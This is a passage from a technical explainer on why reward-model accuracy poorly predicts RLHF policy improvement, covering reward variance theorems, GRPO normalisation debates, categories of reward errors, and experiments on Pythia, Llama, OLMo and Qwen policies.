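Razin, Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a general result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (NeurIPS 2025). They define *reward variance* as the average squared difference between an output's learned reward and the policy's average learned reward, with outputs drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the policy's outputs.

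For a policy with one logit per output, the link to training takes one line. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared pushes, and

Σ πᵢ²(r̂ᵢ − Ĵ)² ≤ Σ πᵢ(r̂ᵢ − Ĵ)² = reward variance

because no probability exceeds 1. If the variance is close to zero, the gradient must be too. The reverse doesn't hold. The flat reward above has a variance of 0.022, almost a third of the true reward's 0.072, but 99% of it comes from d. The squared gradient is about 70 times smaller than the true reward's.

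Their first theorem applies to any language model that generates text one token at a time. Let t be the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by a fixed amount, measured by the learned reward, the true reward or any other. Then

t ≥ C × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the length of the outputs and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The proof also has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, and it does so by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. (C could in principle fall if the network became much more sensitive during training.)

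This lower bound on time shows that low variance makes training slow, but it doesn't show that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, shows that with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is measured by the training reward, which may differ from the true reward.

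The second theorem separates speed from accuracy. For any starting policy over N outputs, there is a reward function with 100% accuracy under which the true reward takes longer than any chosen time T to rise by the desired amount. There is also one with an accuracy of at most 2/N under which the time is at most

C′ / (starting probability of some good output)

The accurate function ranks all outputs correctly, but its rewards all lie within an interval of width 1/T. The inaccurate one gives the good output a reward of 1 and ranks the other outputs in the wrong order, with rewards near 0, like the last row of the table. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies and any choice of test pairs, as long as the KL penalty is small. So at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward functions train the policy quickly and others slowly, and the theorem is not a reason to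 prefer inaccurate reward models.

In the third theorem, two outputs, y and y′, are both good. One reward function gives 1 to y and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for y′. A policy that often produces y but almost never y′ learns quickly from the first function and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The opposite holds for a policy that often produces y′, so neither reward function is better for all policies. This may partly explain why high-scoring reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments did worse when the policy came from a different lineage.

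### Measuring variance on Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they had fine-tuned on sample answers. They relabelled UltraFeedback, a public set of paired responses, with ArmoRM's preferences. They trained reward models on 33,135 pairs and policies on 8,284 prompts.

Five reward models differed in where their training pairs came from. The policy itself generated both responses for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial model multiplied ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking but removes most of the differences in reward on those prompts.

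| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

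The researchers rescaled every model's rewards to the same standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of a model's reward variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is only about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, which does not help the policy choose a response.

The experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, with three runs per condition. Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on some learned rewards raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall. Policies trained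 on accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's.

These figures come from six reward models, including the flattened ArmoRM but not the original, and the flattened model strongly influences them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the other five models identically, so the experiment cannot separate their effects among those models. Only one ranking by true gain fits the published rank correlations: the 50% model first, then 75%, 100%, 25%, flattened ArmoRM and 0%. Without the flattened model, both measures have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true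 gain. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain, and that their set includes this artificial case.

The link between variance and true gain was also weaker when they repeated the experiment:

| Experiment | Variance and learned gain | Variance and true gain | Variance with accuracy, and true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
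| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance consistently predicts how fast the learned reward rises, as the first theorem suggests. It predicts the gain in true reward less well, because raising the learned reward quickly doesn't help much if that reward is wrong. In the last row, all the reward models except the flattened one had similar variances, so variance could explain less of the difference in their results.

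A separate experiment used four public reward models to train several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it always raised its own reward the most. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and never produced the highest true reward. For three policies of about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model produced the highest true reward each time, in line with the third theorem. For three policies of about 3 billion, the same reward model did so every time, though narrowly in one case. The experiments therefore only partly support choosing a different reward model for each policy.

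### Dividing by the spread within each prompt

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change the pattern. When variance is low, random sampling error can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that error too.

GRPO rescales separately for each prompt. As Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, describe it, the method samples a group of responses and uses

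advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

This would fix the problem with the flat reward. A group of eight responses from the starting policy contains no d 92% of the time, so the differences of 0.001 between a, b and c make up the whole spread in reward. In a large group without d, c would have an advantage of 1.70, compared with 1.79 under the true reward.

But few fitted rewards are accurate to a thousandth. If each reward also had random noise of 0.01, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would mostly amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style model,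 but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped most in the middle of training and especially on harder prompts. The paper attributes this to the gradient changing more abruptly on prompts with high reward variance, which makes smaller steps appropriate there. These results can all be right if small differences in reward are mostly real for checkable answers and mostly noise for fitted rewards.

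Yang and colleagues instead change the rewards. For each group of responses, they find the rewards with the largest variance that keep the group's mean unchanged and never reverse a ranking. This gives the top responses the maximum reward, the bottom ones the minimum, and any others a single value in between. They report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. However, the adjustment turns most of the ranking into ties, and it widens gaps between responses whether or not the reward model ordered them correctly.

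### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance is a single number for the whole reward function. Shang and colleagues look at which outputs the errors affect, and sort the errors by what they do to the true reward during training. "Average" in the table means the starting policy's average learned reward, except in the third row, where it means the average true reward:

| Error | Condition | Effect |
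| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | The wrong reward is below the average, and the output is not the best one | The output does not attract probability anyway |
| Benign | The starting policy rarely produces the output | Its push is too small to matter |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output, above the average but likelier than the best one, gets a low reward | The policy does not get stuck on it |
| Harmful | A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | The policy may learn to produce it |
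| Harmful | A bad output, likelier than the best one, gets a reward between the average and the best | The policy gets stuck on it for a while |

Output d meets the conditions of both the second and the fourth row. These don't conflict, because they apply to different lengths of training. The theorem behind the second row compares a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward up to a time T. The two stay within a distance ε of each other if the misjudged outputs start with a probability of at most

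2ε / (Δ × e^(10T))

where Δ is the largest error and the policy has one logit per output. For d, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee lasts until T = 0.3. By then c has risen only from 0.19 to about 0.197. The theorem confirms that rare errors start out harmless, but its guarantee ends long before training does.

The beneficial error is less intuitive. In a controlled experiment, Shang and colleagues used five outputs: a best one with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and three bad ones with −1. In one version, the starting probabilities were 0.05 for the best output, 0.50 for the mediocre one and 0.15 for each bad one. The average is 0, so the pushes are

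- best output: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- mediocre output: 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40

At first, the mediocre output gains so much probability that the best one becomes rarer, even though the best output's reward is above average. The policy then produces the mediocre output almost every time, all the pushes become tiny, and training stalls. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward drops to −0.9. The push on the best output rises to 0.095, the push on the mediocre one becomes −0.05, and the policy moves straight to the best output. The detour through the mediocre output grew longer as the best output's starting probability was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10 to 0.05. Training on sampled outputs instead of exact gradients gave the same pattern.

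Here, initial reward variance would have wrongly predicted faster training under the true reward. The variance starts at 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the wrong one, but training under the true reward is slower because its variance collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre output.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. Their lower bound on the time under the true reward grows as p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability, while their upper bound under the wrong reward grows as 1/p. The ratio between these bounds grows by only about 19% for each tenfold drop in p. The proof also requires p to be below about 1.4%, but the experiments start at 5% or more, so they show the effect outside the range the theorem covers.

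The analysis above treats the outputs as unrelated, but in a neural network, making one output more likely also makes similar ones more likely. If the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, rewarding the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one, and may even be necessary. If their features point in opposite directions, rewarding the mediocre output delays the best one even longer.

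Partial credit is a practical example. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in about half of the runs. In the other runs, the policy learned neither, probably because it produced too few fully correct responses to learn from.

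### How much the categories improve prediction

The first benign category explains why harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong order when the worse response scores below the policy's average. The published results for the 13 reward models give these rank correlations with the gain in true reward:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 |
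| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The improvement is clear for the two Llama policies and close to zero for the others. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations do. Giving less weight to improbable responses, an idea based on the second benign category, did not help consistently. Accuracy predicted the gain even less well when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

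Harm-aware accuracy would not have given a warning about InternLM2-1.8B-Reward either:

| Policy | True gain with the InternLM2 reward model | Best gain with any of the 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.95 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.97 | 2.26 |

Its ordinary accuracy is the same in every row because that measure does not involve the policy. Its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B is 85.0%, near the middle of the 13. Both measures use a fixed set of responses, but during training a policy can move to responses outside that set.

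### What the theory leaves out, and why best-of-n is different

Both sets of theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. With sampled gradients, low reward variance is probably more harmful. The first theorem of Razin and colleagues covers general language models, but the other two assume a separate logit for every possible response, so learning about one response doesn't carry over to any other. Shang and colleagues consider only one prompt, and although they allow related responses, their main theorem treats responses as unrelated. Neither theory covers conversations or tasks with several decisions in sequence.

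Best-of-n avoids the variance problem because it uses only the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its rewards. In the running example, picking the best of four outputs with the flat reward gives an average true reward of 0.71, the same as with the true reward. Picking with the learned reward that overrates d gives 0.68. With policy gradients, the reward that overrates d does better at first than the flat one, which helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.
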